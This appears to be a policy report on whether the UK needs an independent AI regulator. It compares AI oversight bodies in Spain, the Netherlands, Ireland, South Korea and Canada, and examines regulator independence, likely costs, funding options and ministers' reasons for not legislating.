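
AESIA may not be able to fine anyone yet, because members of the Spanish Congress were still proposing amendments in June 2026 to the bill that would give it this power. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) states that AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose penalties of up to €35 million. The newspaper was probably describing the EU's timetable rather than what AESIA could do in practice, since the AI Act sets maximum fines but leaves each country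 to write its own penalty rules.

The start-up plan was for 23 staff in the first year and 41 from 2024, with salaries and related costs of about €2.5 million a year. The division that supervises AI systems was to begin with a head, a specialist and a secretary. Many civil servants were expected to have to move to A Coruña, so the plan included incentives to persuade them.

Recruitment was slow. AESIA announced a competition for permanent staff in March 2025 (AESIA, *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo*, 2026) and awarded 19 posts more than 15 months later, in July 2026 (AESIA, *Resolución de la Dirección*, 2026).

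The total budget of AESIA, Spain's AI agency, is hard to establish. According to the official gazette in July 2025, the ministry would cover AESIA's spending until the agency had a budget approved by law (BOE, 2025). Tables from the Ministerio de Hacienda list AESIA as a new entry in the 2025 state budget, which Spain rolled over from an earlier year, but combine its money with that of other bodies. In August 2026 the cabinet authorised the agency to sign contracts and agreements worth about €1.1 million for 2026, €3 million for 2027 and €2.7 million for 2028. Of the total of about €6.7 million, €2.25 million is for management support, €2 million for university chairs in AI and €1.5 million for a regulatory sandbox. The item closest to enforcement appears to be €100,000 for a system to manage case files. Most of this new money is therefore not for investigations, although salaries are budgeted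 separately and may include those of inspectors.

AESIA's visible work has been advisory. It published 16 guidance documents in December 2025, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026), and in June 2026 the advisory committee of its "ideas laboratory" brought together experts from universities, business and government (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). The guidance came early enough to help companies prepare, but it will need some revision because the Digital Omnibus changed the dates.

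Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) has long experience of fining companies, but it received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than in 2024 (AEPD). What happened to the complaints queue at the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is a reason to worry about giving the AEPD responsibility for border control and biometrics as well.

### The Netherlands: a coordinator inside the data-protection authority

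The Dutch had a strong reason to act early. Their tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring system that counted foreign nationality against people. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

In 2023 the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a unit to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. The government gave it €1 million for that year, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. The unit cannot issue fines itself, but it looks for risks that affect several sectors, publishes regular reports on them and helps regulators interpret the law consistently.

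The AP, the Dutch data protection authority that houses the algorithm coordinator, can issue fines. It is an independent public body with its own legal personality, and the Crown appoints its chair for six years on a minister's nomination. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits affair and €3.7 million over an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In September 2024 it fined Clearview AI, the face-search company that the ICO was still fighting in the UK courts, €30.5 million. All these fines were issued under data-protection law. Having the coordinator and the fining power in one organisation is an advantage over the UK's voluntary forum of regulators, because staff who notice a pattern can pass it to colleagues who can act on it.

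The Netherlands also has an equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found in February 2025 that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex. The system showed advertisements for receptionist jobs mostly to women and for mechanic jobs mostly to men. The institute's rulings are not binding, so it could not force Facebook to change the system. The case is still one of the closest real ones to the CV example, because the discrimination came from a technology company and not from an employer.

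In November 2024, the AP and the RDI, the regulator for digital infrastructure, advised the Dutch government to rely on sector regulators where they existed to enforce the AI Act. Financial regulators, for example, would oversee AI in finance. The AP would take most of the high-risk uses that affect people's rights, and it would coordinate the whole system jointly with the RDI. The advice was sensible, but it needed legislation to take effect, and the Netherlands missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for formally naming its authorities.

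### Ireland: a central office over many regulators

Ireland has an outsized role in AI oversight because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. By September 2025 its government had designated 15 authorities under the AI Act, including the central bank, the media regulator, the medicines regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission, which already hears discrimination claims by employees and job applicants.

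Fifteen authorities cannot all hire teams of AI engineers. In February 2026 the government published the outline of a bill to create an AI Office of Ireland, a statutory body linked to the enterprise department. The office would

- coordinate the 15 authorities,
- act as Ireland's contact point for Brussels,
- keep a central pool of technical experts for the others to use, and
- run a regulatory sandbox.

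The government wanted the office to open by 1 August 2026, the day before the Act's main enforcement date. Until a law creates the office, the enterprise department does the coordinating. Under this plan, the sector authorities keep their own heads, staff and budgets, so the new office would be cheaper than a regulator that took over their work.

Under the Irish design, an applicant rejected by a biased CV tool could go to a body that already knows employment law, and that body could borrow an engineer to examine the tool. Most UK regulators know the law in their own sector but have no engineers to borrow. Under such a design, a sector regulator may still have other priorities, so the central office that lends the experts would also need some way to make it act.

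Ireland's best-known actions on AI have again come from data-protection law. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend the practice for the posts in dispute. The Commission had intervened during training, before any harm to a particular person. But the action worked because the training used personal data, so the same approach would not help with an AI system that treats people unfairly without breaking data-protection rules.

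### South Korea: enforcement by a ministry

South Korea has no separate AI regulator. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it with its own staff and money. The President appoints the minister. The ministry also pays for AI research and helps Korean companies compete, so its total budget is a poor measure of what it spends on enforcement.

The Act covers "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, loan decisions, healthcare and some public services. Companies must tell people in advance when a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a breach. Companies need only try to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights, although public bodies are supposed to favour products that have been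 assessed in this way.

The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about £15,000). In the earlier example, proper bias testing cost a CV-tool vendor £40,000 a year, so a vendor certain to be caught and fined the maximum once would still save money by skipping the tests. An order to correct the product would be a more serious threat.

The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. It set up a help desk for companies instead. A grace period is reasonable for a new law, and the EU has in effect given companies a longer one, but it has left the people affected with little enforcement in 2026.

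Korean civil society groups have found a deeper problem, which is that the law places its main duties on companies that develop AI or offer it as a product or service. An employer or hospital that only uses a system generally counts as a "user", whom the law protects, while the job applicant or patient has few rights under it. The UK has almost the opposite problem, since the deployer carries most of the responsibility and the developer very little. The JCHR's proposal to give each company in the supply chain its own duties would avoid both problems.

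Korea does have an independent regulator for personal data, the Personal Information Protection Commission, and it has been bolder. In February 2025 it got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea over privacy concerns. The app returned about two months later, after the company made changes.

### Is the chair right?

Sobel's statement is fair if "fit for purpose" means a system that already protects people from harmful AI in hiring, benefits and policing. The EU has postponed its rules on those uses, and the Spanish and Korean authorities have mainly given advice. As in the UK, the fines and orders that had an effect came mostly from data-protection regulators using laws older than the AI statutes.

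The foreign designs may still be sound. The EU's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so it is too early to judge whether they prevent discrimination. Article 77 is a good idea that the UK could copy whether or not it created a single regulator.

The delays in setting up EU authorities are the most useful evidence for the UK. EU countries had a year from the AI Act's entry into force to name their authorities, and enough were late that the EU gave this as one reason for postponing people's protection by 16 months. Spain created its agency before the Act was final but took until July 2026 to award 19 permanent posts. If Parliament passed an AI Bill, it should expect the new body to need at least two years before it could assess many systems, and should fund the body to recruit before companies' duties began.

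### The nearest match for each UK proposal

| Authority | Legal form and head | Staff and money | Use of powers | Closest UK proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, which appoints its head | 145 staff in July 2026; EU budget | Code of practice and reporting channels; no fines yet | Frontier-AI regulator |
| Spain's AESIA | State agency under the digital ministry; board appoints the director on the proposal of a secretary of state | 41 posts and €2.5 million in staff costs planned for 2024; state budget | Guidance and advice; power to fine depends on a bill | JCHR's AI oversight body |
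| Dutch AP's coordination unit | Unit of an independent regulator; Crown appoints the chair on a minister's nomination | €3.6 million a year from 2026; state budget | Risk reports; the AP itself fines under data-protection law | Lord Holmes's AI Authority |
| AI Office of Ireland | Planned statutory body linked to the enterprise department | Would share experts with 15 authorities that keep their own budgets | Existing regulators act under older laws | Policy Connect's National AI Centre |
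| South Korea's science ministry | Government department; President appoints the minister | Ministry's own staff and budget | Help and guidance; no fines for at least a year | None |

AESIA least resembles the oversight body the JCHR proposes. Both deal only with AI and cover many sectors, but AESIA's president is a secretary of state, which would rule out the independence the JCHR wants. AESIA would disappoint the signatories of the campaigners' joint letter for the same reason.

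The AI Office more closely resembles the frontier regulator suggested by the business committee's findings, since both would focus on a few powerful models. Holmes's authority would do most of what the Dutch unit does, but it would not work alongside a data-protection regulator that can issue fines. Policy Connect's centre would go further than the Irish office by filling gaps itself.

No UK proposal follows the Korean model. The nearest equivalent would be giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers while leaving it inside the science department. The same ministers would then be responsible for both promoting AI and punishing the companies that misuse it.

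## Independence from ministers and funding in the UK

If ministers controlled an AI regulator, they would have conflicts of interest, because the government promotes AI and also buys AI systems and uses them on the public. The Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that Kanishka Narayan became Minister of State for AI in July 2026, working in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and attending Cabinet meetings.

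If ministers set the oversight body's budget and chose its chair, they would not need to order it to drop a case against a government department, because its managers would know that the case could affect their next budget. For example, if the body suspended the Department for Work and Pensions' fraud model for bias, the department might lose savings it had promised the Treasury. Cases against private companies could be awkward too. The body might want to act against an American developer a week after ministers had welcomed that company's plans for a British data centre.

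### Five tests of independence

A regulator's independence depends mainly on whether an Act of Parliament created it, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who controls its funding, whether ministers can tell it what to do, and who receives its reports.

| Test | EHRC | Information Commission (formerly ICO) | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Equality Act 2006 | Data Protection Act 2018, amended in 2025 | Office of Communications Act 2002 |
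| Appointment | Minister appoints the chair and commissioners | King appoints the chair on a minister's recommendation; minister appoints the other non-executives | Minister appoints the chair and other non-executives |
| Dismissal | Minister, on grounds such as unfitness | Chair: only if both Houses of Parliament ask the King; other non-executives: minister, on set grounds | Minister, on grounds such as misbehaviour |
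| Money | Yearly government grant | Mostly a fee, at rates ministers set | Mostly industry fees, within a spending limit |
| Direction | Minister must consider the case for leaving it as free as reasonably possible | No ministerial power to direct its casework | Minister can order changes to draft online-safety codes on limited grounds |
| Annual report | To the minister, who lays it before Parliament | Straight to Parliament | To the minister, who lays it before Parliament |

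All three have a fairly secure legal basis. Lord Holmes's AI Authority would have a weaker one, since a minister would create it by regulations and could probably change it the same way, with less scrutiny than a bill gets.

Appointments are a weak point in regulators' independence from ministers. In July 2025 the JCHR and another parliamentary committee questioned Mary-Ann Stephenson, the government's choice to chair the EHRC, and declined to endorse her. The committees could only advise, and the appointment went ahead, as the commission announced in *News from the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2025). Stephenson has since publicly criticised the EHRC's funding, so a minister's choice does not always produce a compliant regulator. In 2021 an interview panel found Paul Dacre, a former editor of the Daily Mail, unsuitable to chair Ofcom. Ministers restarted the competition and let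 him apply again, though he later withdrew.

*Vital institutions 01* (Ali and Pegram, 2026) recommends that the government consider giving parliamentary committees more of a lead in appointing future chairs of the EHRC. The Baring Foundation's summary of the report lists perceptions of political bias among the causes of the EHRC's recent difficulties. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's forecasts, is a stronger precedent because the Treasury Committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of the people who run it. An AI regulator that investigates government departments needs similar protection.

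The chair of the Information Commission is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Strong protection from dismissal can cause problems if one person holds all the power, as the Information Commissioner did until September 2026. John Edwards voluntarily stepped back from that post on 26 February to allow an independent workplace investigation, according to the ICO's *Annual report covering report* (2026), and officials proposed that a stand-in sign the accounts. The new board should cope better with such an absence, although ministers now choose more of the people in charge.

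Ministers' power to order changes to Ofcom's draft codes, for reasons such as national security or public safety, would be a bad model for AI. The JCHR wants codes to contain most of the detailed AI rules, so a minister with a broad version of this power could weaken the rules on police software without interfering in any particular case.

Ministers can also influence a regulator through its funding. William Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO had received funding from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to speed up regulation, to explore more experiments in its sandbox. Stephenson told the same hearing that the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its last spending review, but it never had that discussion with the EHRC.

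The Minister for Women and Equalities laid the EHRC's 2024–25 report before Parliament on 21 July 2025, according to WiredGov's *EHRC publishes annual report and accounts for 2024-25* (2025). Having a minister present annual accounts matters little, but no minister should be able to delay a report on a department's use of AI. Policy Connect wants its proposed National AI Centre to report every year to government and Parliament, ideally to a new joint committee. A joint committee would also suit the JCHR's proposed body, because the existing committees on business and human rights would each cover only part of its work.

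Policy Connect's plan gives the centre less independence in an emergency. If a system was already causing serious harm, the centre could ask the Secretary of State for an immediate injunction to stop it during an investigation. A minister would therefore decide whether to stop a system that another minister's department might be using.

### Canada's abandoned AI commissioner

Canada came close to putting its AI regulator inside a ministry. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The innovation minister would have enforced most of the Act and could have designated a senior official in the same department as AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have assisted the minister, using whatever powers the minister chose to delegate.

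This arrangement failed nearly every test of independence. The bill mentioned the post, but the minister did not have to fill it. The commissioner would have had no fixed term, no separate budget and no protection from dismissal. The department also funded AI research and helped Canadian AI companies grow. Critics, including Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to the commissioner's lack of independence.

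The government argued that policy and enforcement needed to develop closely together in the early years. This is a fair point about a new technology, because officials who write rules can learn a lot from inspectors who apply them. But officials and inspectors could share what they learn without working for the same minister. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have given the commissioner some powers directly but kept the post inside the department.

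The bill also excluded federal government institutions, so the commissioner would not have had to investigate the minister's colleagues. This reduced the conflict of interest, but only by leaving people unprotected from the government's own systems. The same exclusion in the UK would leave out benefit claimants and many of the other people the JCHR wants to protect.

Canada's Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended all unfinished government bills. MPs were still examining it in committee after two and a half years. The proposed regulator's lack of independence was easy for opponents to criticise, but it did not by itself cause the bill to fail, since critics had many other complaints and Trudeau's reasons had nothing to do with AI. A British bill that put its regulator inside a department would probably meet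 the same objection.

### Has the EHRC's budget fallen by 35%?

Stephenson told the JCHR that the EHRC's budget had been frozen since 2012, when £17.1 million was the minimum it needed for its statutory functions, and that the freeze amounted to a 35% cut.

The EHRC's budget was nearly frozen between 2023–24 and 2025–26. According to its *Annual report and accounts 2024–25*, the budget was £17.1 million in 2023–24 and £17.5 million in 2024–25, when ministers added £350,000 halfway through the year. It fell back to £17.157 million for 2025–26.

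The 35% looks too high. In the same accounts, the EHRC calculates that its budget would have reached £24.2 million if it had kept up with inflation since 2012. The original 2024–25 budget was £6.7 million, or 28%, below that. The 2025–26 budget was 29% below the same figure, or slightly more after another year of inflation. A 35% cut would imply an inflation-matched budget of about £26.3 million.

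A cut of nearly 30% is still severe, and it would look larger if measured from a year earlier than 2012. The EHRC had about £70 million a year when it opened in 2007, although at that time it also gave out grants and ran a helpline. According to the EHRC's *Strategic Plan 2025–28*, the budget has also fallen since 2010.

The accounts also show that the EHRC spent only £17.27 million in 2024–25, less than its original budget. It had started the year expecting staff costs to exceed the budget by £1 million, so it left posts empty, and it postponed some work because of the general election. By the end of the year it had the equivalent of 189 full-time staff, 14.5 fewer than a year earlier. The underspend looks more like the result of uncertain funding than evidence that the EHRC had too much money, though a sceptical minister might argue otherwise. Ali and Pegram recommend multi-year budgets,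 which would make it safer to fill vacancies.

Most people who leave the EHRC do so for a promotion in the Civil Service. That is natural for a small organisation, but an investigator may be reluctant to embarrass a department she hopes to join. An AI regulator would have the same problem with developers, which can pay engineers far more than the regulator can.

### What an AI regulator might cost

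According to its accounts, the EHRC spent £17.27 million and had 189.19 full-time equivalent staff, which is about £91,300 per employee, including offices and IT. At that rate, an oversight body would cost roughly £13.7 million a year with 150 staff and £45.6 million with 500.

An AI regulator would need more engineers and statisticians than the EHRC, whose staff cost about £72,000 each to employ. If 30% of the new body's staff were specialists who cost £150,000 each, the smaller body would have 45 of them and the larger one 150. Each specialist would cost about £78,000 more than an EHRC employee.

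The body would also need more outside help. The EHRC's external spending, which includes barristers, translation and design, was £534,000 in 2024–25. One long case against a large developer could use up much of that. The last row of the table therefore adds 20% for litigation, computing and independent testers.

| Estimated annual cost | 150 staff | 500 staff |
|---|---|---|
| At the EHRC's spending per employee | £13.7 million | £45.6 million |
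| With 30% specialist staff | £17.2 million | £57.3 million |
| With a further 20% for outside costs | £20.6 million | £68.8 million |

These figures are estimates in 2024–25 prices and exclude the cost of setting up the body. Only the first row comes directly from published accounts. The share of specialists, their pay and the 20% are assumptions.

The ICO's spending per employee is a rough check on the EHRC's figure. The ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) shows an income of £111.9 million in 2025–26 and a result £5.5 million better than budget. If the ICO had budgeted to break even, it spent about £106 million, or between £97,000 and £106,000 for each of its roughly 1,000 to 1,100 employees. That is somewhat more than the EHRC spends. Ofcom probably spends more per employee than either, because it has hired so many technologists.

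The smaller body would be about the size of the EU's AI Office. It could coordinate other regulators and monitor a few high-risk uses, but it would struggle to also approve many systems. The larger one would cost about four times as much as the EHRC but considerably less than the Information Commission.

### Who should pay

MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that the Open Rights Group wants an AI watchdog that is independent of both government and industry, adequately funded and accountable to Parliament. Independence from both is difficult because ministers gain influence over a body they fund, and companies may too.

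| Source of money | UK example | Who controls the amount | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury grant | EHRC: £17.157 million in 2025–26 | Ministers | Cuts after an unwelcome investigation |
| Fee on organisations that use personal data | ICO: £98.0 million forecast for 2025–26 | Ministers, who set the rates | Organisations that use no AI pay for its regulation |
| Industry fees | Ofcom: fees from broadcasters, telecoms companies and large online services | Ofcom, within a government spending limit | Large payers lobby over the budget |
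| Charges for approval | Medicines regulator: charges for assessing products | Fees set in regulations | Pressure to approve quickly |
| Levy on large AI developers | None yet | Parliament, if the Act contained a formula | A few companies provide most of the money |

A Treasury grant keeps companies' money out of the regulator, and taxpayers have good reason to pay for investigations of public services. But ministers can cut the grant without explaining why. Parliament could reduce that risk by having MPs examine the budget directly, as they do for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Government MPs might still side with ministers, but they would have to do so more openly.

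Most organisations that handle personal data pay the ICO an annual data-protection fee. Since February 2025 the smallest have paid £52 and the largest £3,763, so no company can threaten the regulator by withholding its fee. Fee income was on course to rise from £73.8 million in 2024–25 to £98.0 million in 2025–26, while government funding was forecast to fall from £17.1 million to £7.8 million, according to the ICO's *Management accounts* (2026). Nearly two-fifths of the extra fee income would therefore only replace government funding.

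Raising the fee by 21% would cover the highest estimate of the smaller AI body's cost. This would add about £11 a year for the smallest organisations and £790 for the largest. The increase would be easy to collect, but a plumber who keeps a customer list would help pay for testing language models, while a developer in California would pay at most a few hundred pounds more.

The ICO also keeps some of the fines it collects. It forecast £4.4 million from this in 2025–26, about 4% of its income, and it recovered £18.7 million in fines for the government. Keeping a small share to cover legal costs is reasonable. If an AI regulator relied on fines for much of its funding, it would have a reason to pursue rich offenders over harmful ones, and it would lose income when companies obeyed the law.

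**Industry fees.** Ofcom charges the industries it regulates, and its online-safety fees are designed for services with worldwide revenue of at least £250 million. This puts the cost on companies that create work for the regulator and exempts small firms. But companies that pay for a regulator may start to see themselves as its customers. Unlike the public, they can also afford to hire people to argue about its budget every year.

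**Charges for approval.** The medicines regulator charges companies to assess their products. In 2005 the Commons Health Committee warned that the regulator was competing with other European regulators for this income and might lose sight of public health as a result. A single British AI regulator would have less competition, but it would still earn more by processing more applications. If 60 of its staff, at the EHRC's average cost per employee, assessed 240 systems a year, it would have to charge about £22,800 per system to cover the cost. The vendor in the CV example sold its tool to the retailer for £15,000, so its first sale would not cover the charge, and it might avoid applying when later changes needed approval. Lower charges for small vendors would help, as would charging the same for refusals as for approvals.

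**A levy on large developers** would fit the JCHR's principle that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. If ten developers shared the £20.6 million equally, each would pay about £2.1 million. In practice the market leader might pay half, and the body would then lose about £10 million if that company left the UK. The Treasury could guarantee to cover any shortfall, so that a developer could not gain influence by threatening to leave. Parliament could also set the levy formula in the Act, based on UK revenue and fixed for five years, so that neither ministers nor developers could reopen it after a difficult case.

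A mixture looks better than any one of these. A levy could pay for work on private companies, approval charges could cover part of the cost of assessments, and a multi-year grant examined by MPs could pay for investigations of government. The body should keep all three in one budget, so that a drop in applications or a dispute with one developer would not stop an investigation.

### Would existing regulators use the money better?

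The figures support Stephenson's view that the government should fund existing regulators first. Raising the EHRC's 2025–26 budget to the inflation-matched figure would cost about £7 million, roughly a third of the highest estimate for a 150-person AI body. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that with more money the EHRC could do more on social security and criminal justice, and look at how AI might benefit disabled people through assistive technology.

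A new body would also have to pay for support services, such as finance and IT, that existing regulators already have. These services account for 39% of the EHRC's spending on staff. If the same proportion of a 150-person body worked in support, only about 90 people would be left to regulate AI. An existing regulator could probably add 90 specialists without hiring nearly 60 more support staff.

But if ministers divided the £20.6 million equally among the 13 regulators concerned with AI, each would get about £1.6 million. That would be enough to employ ten specialists at £150,000 each, with almost nothing left for computing or legal costs. A shared team of experts would avoid this problem, which is part of the case for a coordinator.

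Computer Weekly reports that regulators see capacity, rather than powers, as the main constraint. But a larger budget would not let the EHRC refuse approval for a CV tool, or make any regulator responsible for HMRC's decisions on child benefit. Parliament could give these jobs to an existing regulator, but that regulator would need the same specialists and money as a new body, and its existing duties would compete for them.

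The government could increase the EHRC's grant without waiting for an AI Bill. If Parliament later created a new body, that body could reduce its overheads by sharing support services with an existing regulator. Ofcom and the Information Commission already share an office. The Treasury might cut the EHRC's grant to pay for the new body, arguing that another body now dealt with AI. Parliament should examine the two budgets together, because the new body would depend on the EHRC to take many of the discrimination cases it found.

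## Why ministers have not legislated

Labour promised in July 2024 to seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would follow within a year and would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Security Institute (AISI) more distance from ministers. By June 2025 ministers had put the bill off for at least another year so that it could cover other subjects, including copyright.

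Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and AI policy moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office and a larger business department. Kanishka Narayan remained responsible for AI. When Liam Byrne asked about regulation in September, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

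The government had two months to answer the report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, so its reply was due on 14 November, but it had not replied by early December. Departments often miss this deadline, so the delay is weak evidence of what ministers will decide. Reynolds's reported remarks are the nearest thing to an answer, but they concern frontier models and barely address the committee's main recommendations.

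### Existing law and targeted bans

Narayan explained the government's reasoning most fully at a February hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said AI was more like the internet than like medicine. Existing laws apply to it, and in most areas regulators check compliance after release. If a harm falls outside those laws, ministers close the gap. For example, the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the live web, so ministers sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to cover them.

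This approach has considerable advantages. A ban on tools that "undress" people is easy to understand and needs no general definition of AI and no new regulator. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited the action against images made with such tools and a social media ban for under-16s as proof that the government acts decisively on new harms.

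But ministers can't ban a harm until somebody notices it. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that bereaved parents' testimony had helped persuade ministers to act quickly on online safety. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV tool cannot give that kind of testimony, because she doesn't know what the tool did. Targeted bans can also come late. The offence of creating sexualised deepfakes of adults was not yet in force when Grok began producing them.

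The government could look for hidden gaps without waiting for a scandal. In 2023, a Commons committee asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, and its present chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether anyone had finished it. He said he had not seen "a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He agreed that he was confident about his own department's areas but could not vouch for others. This seriously weakens the claim that existing law is enough, since ministers had not checked it across government.

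Some of Narayan's other answers had the same problem. He listed the Human Rights Act among the laws that apply to developers, but Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that it binds only public authorities. When she asked which regulators could block a risky system, he cited the conditions for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act. Organisations have to meet those conditions, but no regulator checks this before they switch a system on. Lord Murray then asked how anyone monitors the safeguards in practice, and Narayan offered to write to the committee.

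Narayan worried that offenders were automating faster than regulators, and he did not claim that enforcement was good enough. He mentioned a new fund to help regulators build their AI skills. The fund would help with enforcement but would not give any regulator the power to approve a system before it is used.

His October speech may support the case for a regulator more than he intended. He said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the inspectors got their authority from an Act of Parliament, which let them enter mills without the owners' consent. AISI has more than 100 technical experts but no comparable legal right.

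### Waiting for international rules

Ministers also say that no country can deal with AI alone. On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
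- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027.

The case for international agreement is strong for frontier models. American and Chinese companies develop most of the best ones, and a British ban on building superintelligence would not bind a laboratory in California. Open-weight models cross borders especially easily. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover developers outside Parliament's reach.

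An agreement would still need national laws behind it. If a developer failed to report an incident, someone would need the power to demand the report and punish the company for hiding it. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories, but without a law they could stay only as long as the company wanted them.

The UK has also been slow to adopt the international rules it helped to write, and still has not ratified the Framework Convention. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that he saw "no significant obstacles" to implementing it, although this would take an extensive programme of work. He said it was an open question whether implementing it would mean wider duties for private companies. Ministers who wanted international rules to come first could start by ratifying the convention.

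The argument for waiting for international agreement is weak for hiring, benefits and policing. British employment law governs how a British retailer screens British applicants, and the UK can set those rules without agreement from the G20. Common standards would make compliance cheaper for vendors that sell in several countries, but the UK did not need them to pass its existing discrimination laws.

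### Could a national law cost the UK access to AI?

Reynolds's main argument was that if the UK took a legal step, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". According to Constantin, he also thought it would be counter-productive to legally require independent testing before release, and said that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

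Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead American developers to end AISI's early access to their models, leaving the government knowing less about dangerous capabilities than it does now. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI can hardly rely on developers to accept an unwelcome test result if they would leave over a legal duty to be tested.

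Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and he is right about the law. The EU has done this for 27 countries, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But a company can respond to a country's terms by not selling there, so answering Reynolds's warning also requires evidence about whether companies would do that.

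Companies do sometimes withhold products:

| Product | Where | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023; returned after changes | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | EU | Withheld from 2024 | Mainly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU | Arrived in April 2025, about six months after the American launch | Competition law |
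| Apple's strongest iCloud encryption | UK | Withdrawn from new users in February 2025 | A government demand for access to users' data |

The last case is the most relevant to Reynolds's argument, because Apple withdrew a feature from Britain alone. Apple did this because the government wanted access to encrypted data, which could have weakened the product for everyone. A bias test or a safety check is a much smaller demand on a company. None of the four cases concerned a law written specifically for AI, so companies can withhold products even when Parliament has passed no AI Act.

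In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of regulation, Smith (2026) cites figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They show that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames "regulatory friction", but the UK delays and refusals occurred without a British AI law, and the EU figure is only four percentage points higher. If the EU's AI Act caused that whole difference, copying it would affect about four more releases in every hundred. The true effect could be smaller, because the EU also has stricter competition rules for large platforms, or larger, because the UK is a smaller market and companies may be more willing to skip it. The figures also combine short delays with permanent refusals.

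The access argument is reasonable when applied to compulsory tests that only the UK demands. Parliament could reduce the risk by accepting evidence that developers already produce for the EU or California. Some developers also seem willing to accept more rules. Burnham told Byrne that people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed, though they may have meant international rules rather than a separate British test.

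The argument applies much less to the systems that the JCHR is most concerned about:

| Possible rule | Who would have to comply | Could a frontier developer respond by withholding a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing of frontier models before release | The developer | Yes |
| Information about biases in a model used for CV tools | The developer and the vendor | Possibly, or it could forbid customers to use the model for recruitment |
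| Bias tests on the finished CV tool | The vendor | Unlikely, since the rule asks nothing of the developer |
| Approval of live facial recognition | The police force and a specialist manufacturer | No, because these systems do not depend on frontier models |
| Tests and notices for benefit fraud checks | The Department for Work and Pensions | No, if the department runs its own model |

The second row is the difficult one, because the company best able to prevent harm will sometimes be a developer in California. If that developer refused to describe its training data, the vendor could switch to a more open competitor, and a tool that scores CVs probably doesn't need the newest model. Some vendors would lose a product they liked, which is a real loss but a far smaller one than Britain losing access to frontier AI.

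### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While ministers argued against a general AI law, they were adding AI powers to a bill on cyber security. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. He said it would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. The government tabled an amendment to the bill a week later.

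Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the new clause as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would come in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, its developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. Smith also objects that the government introduced such wide powers at the last main stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine them.

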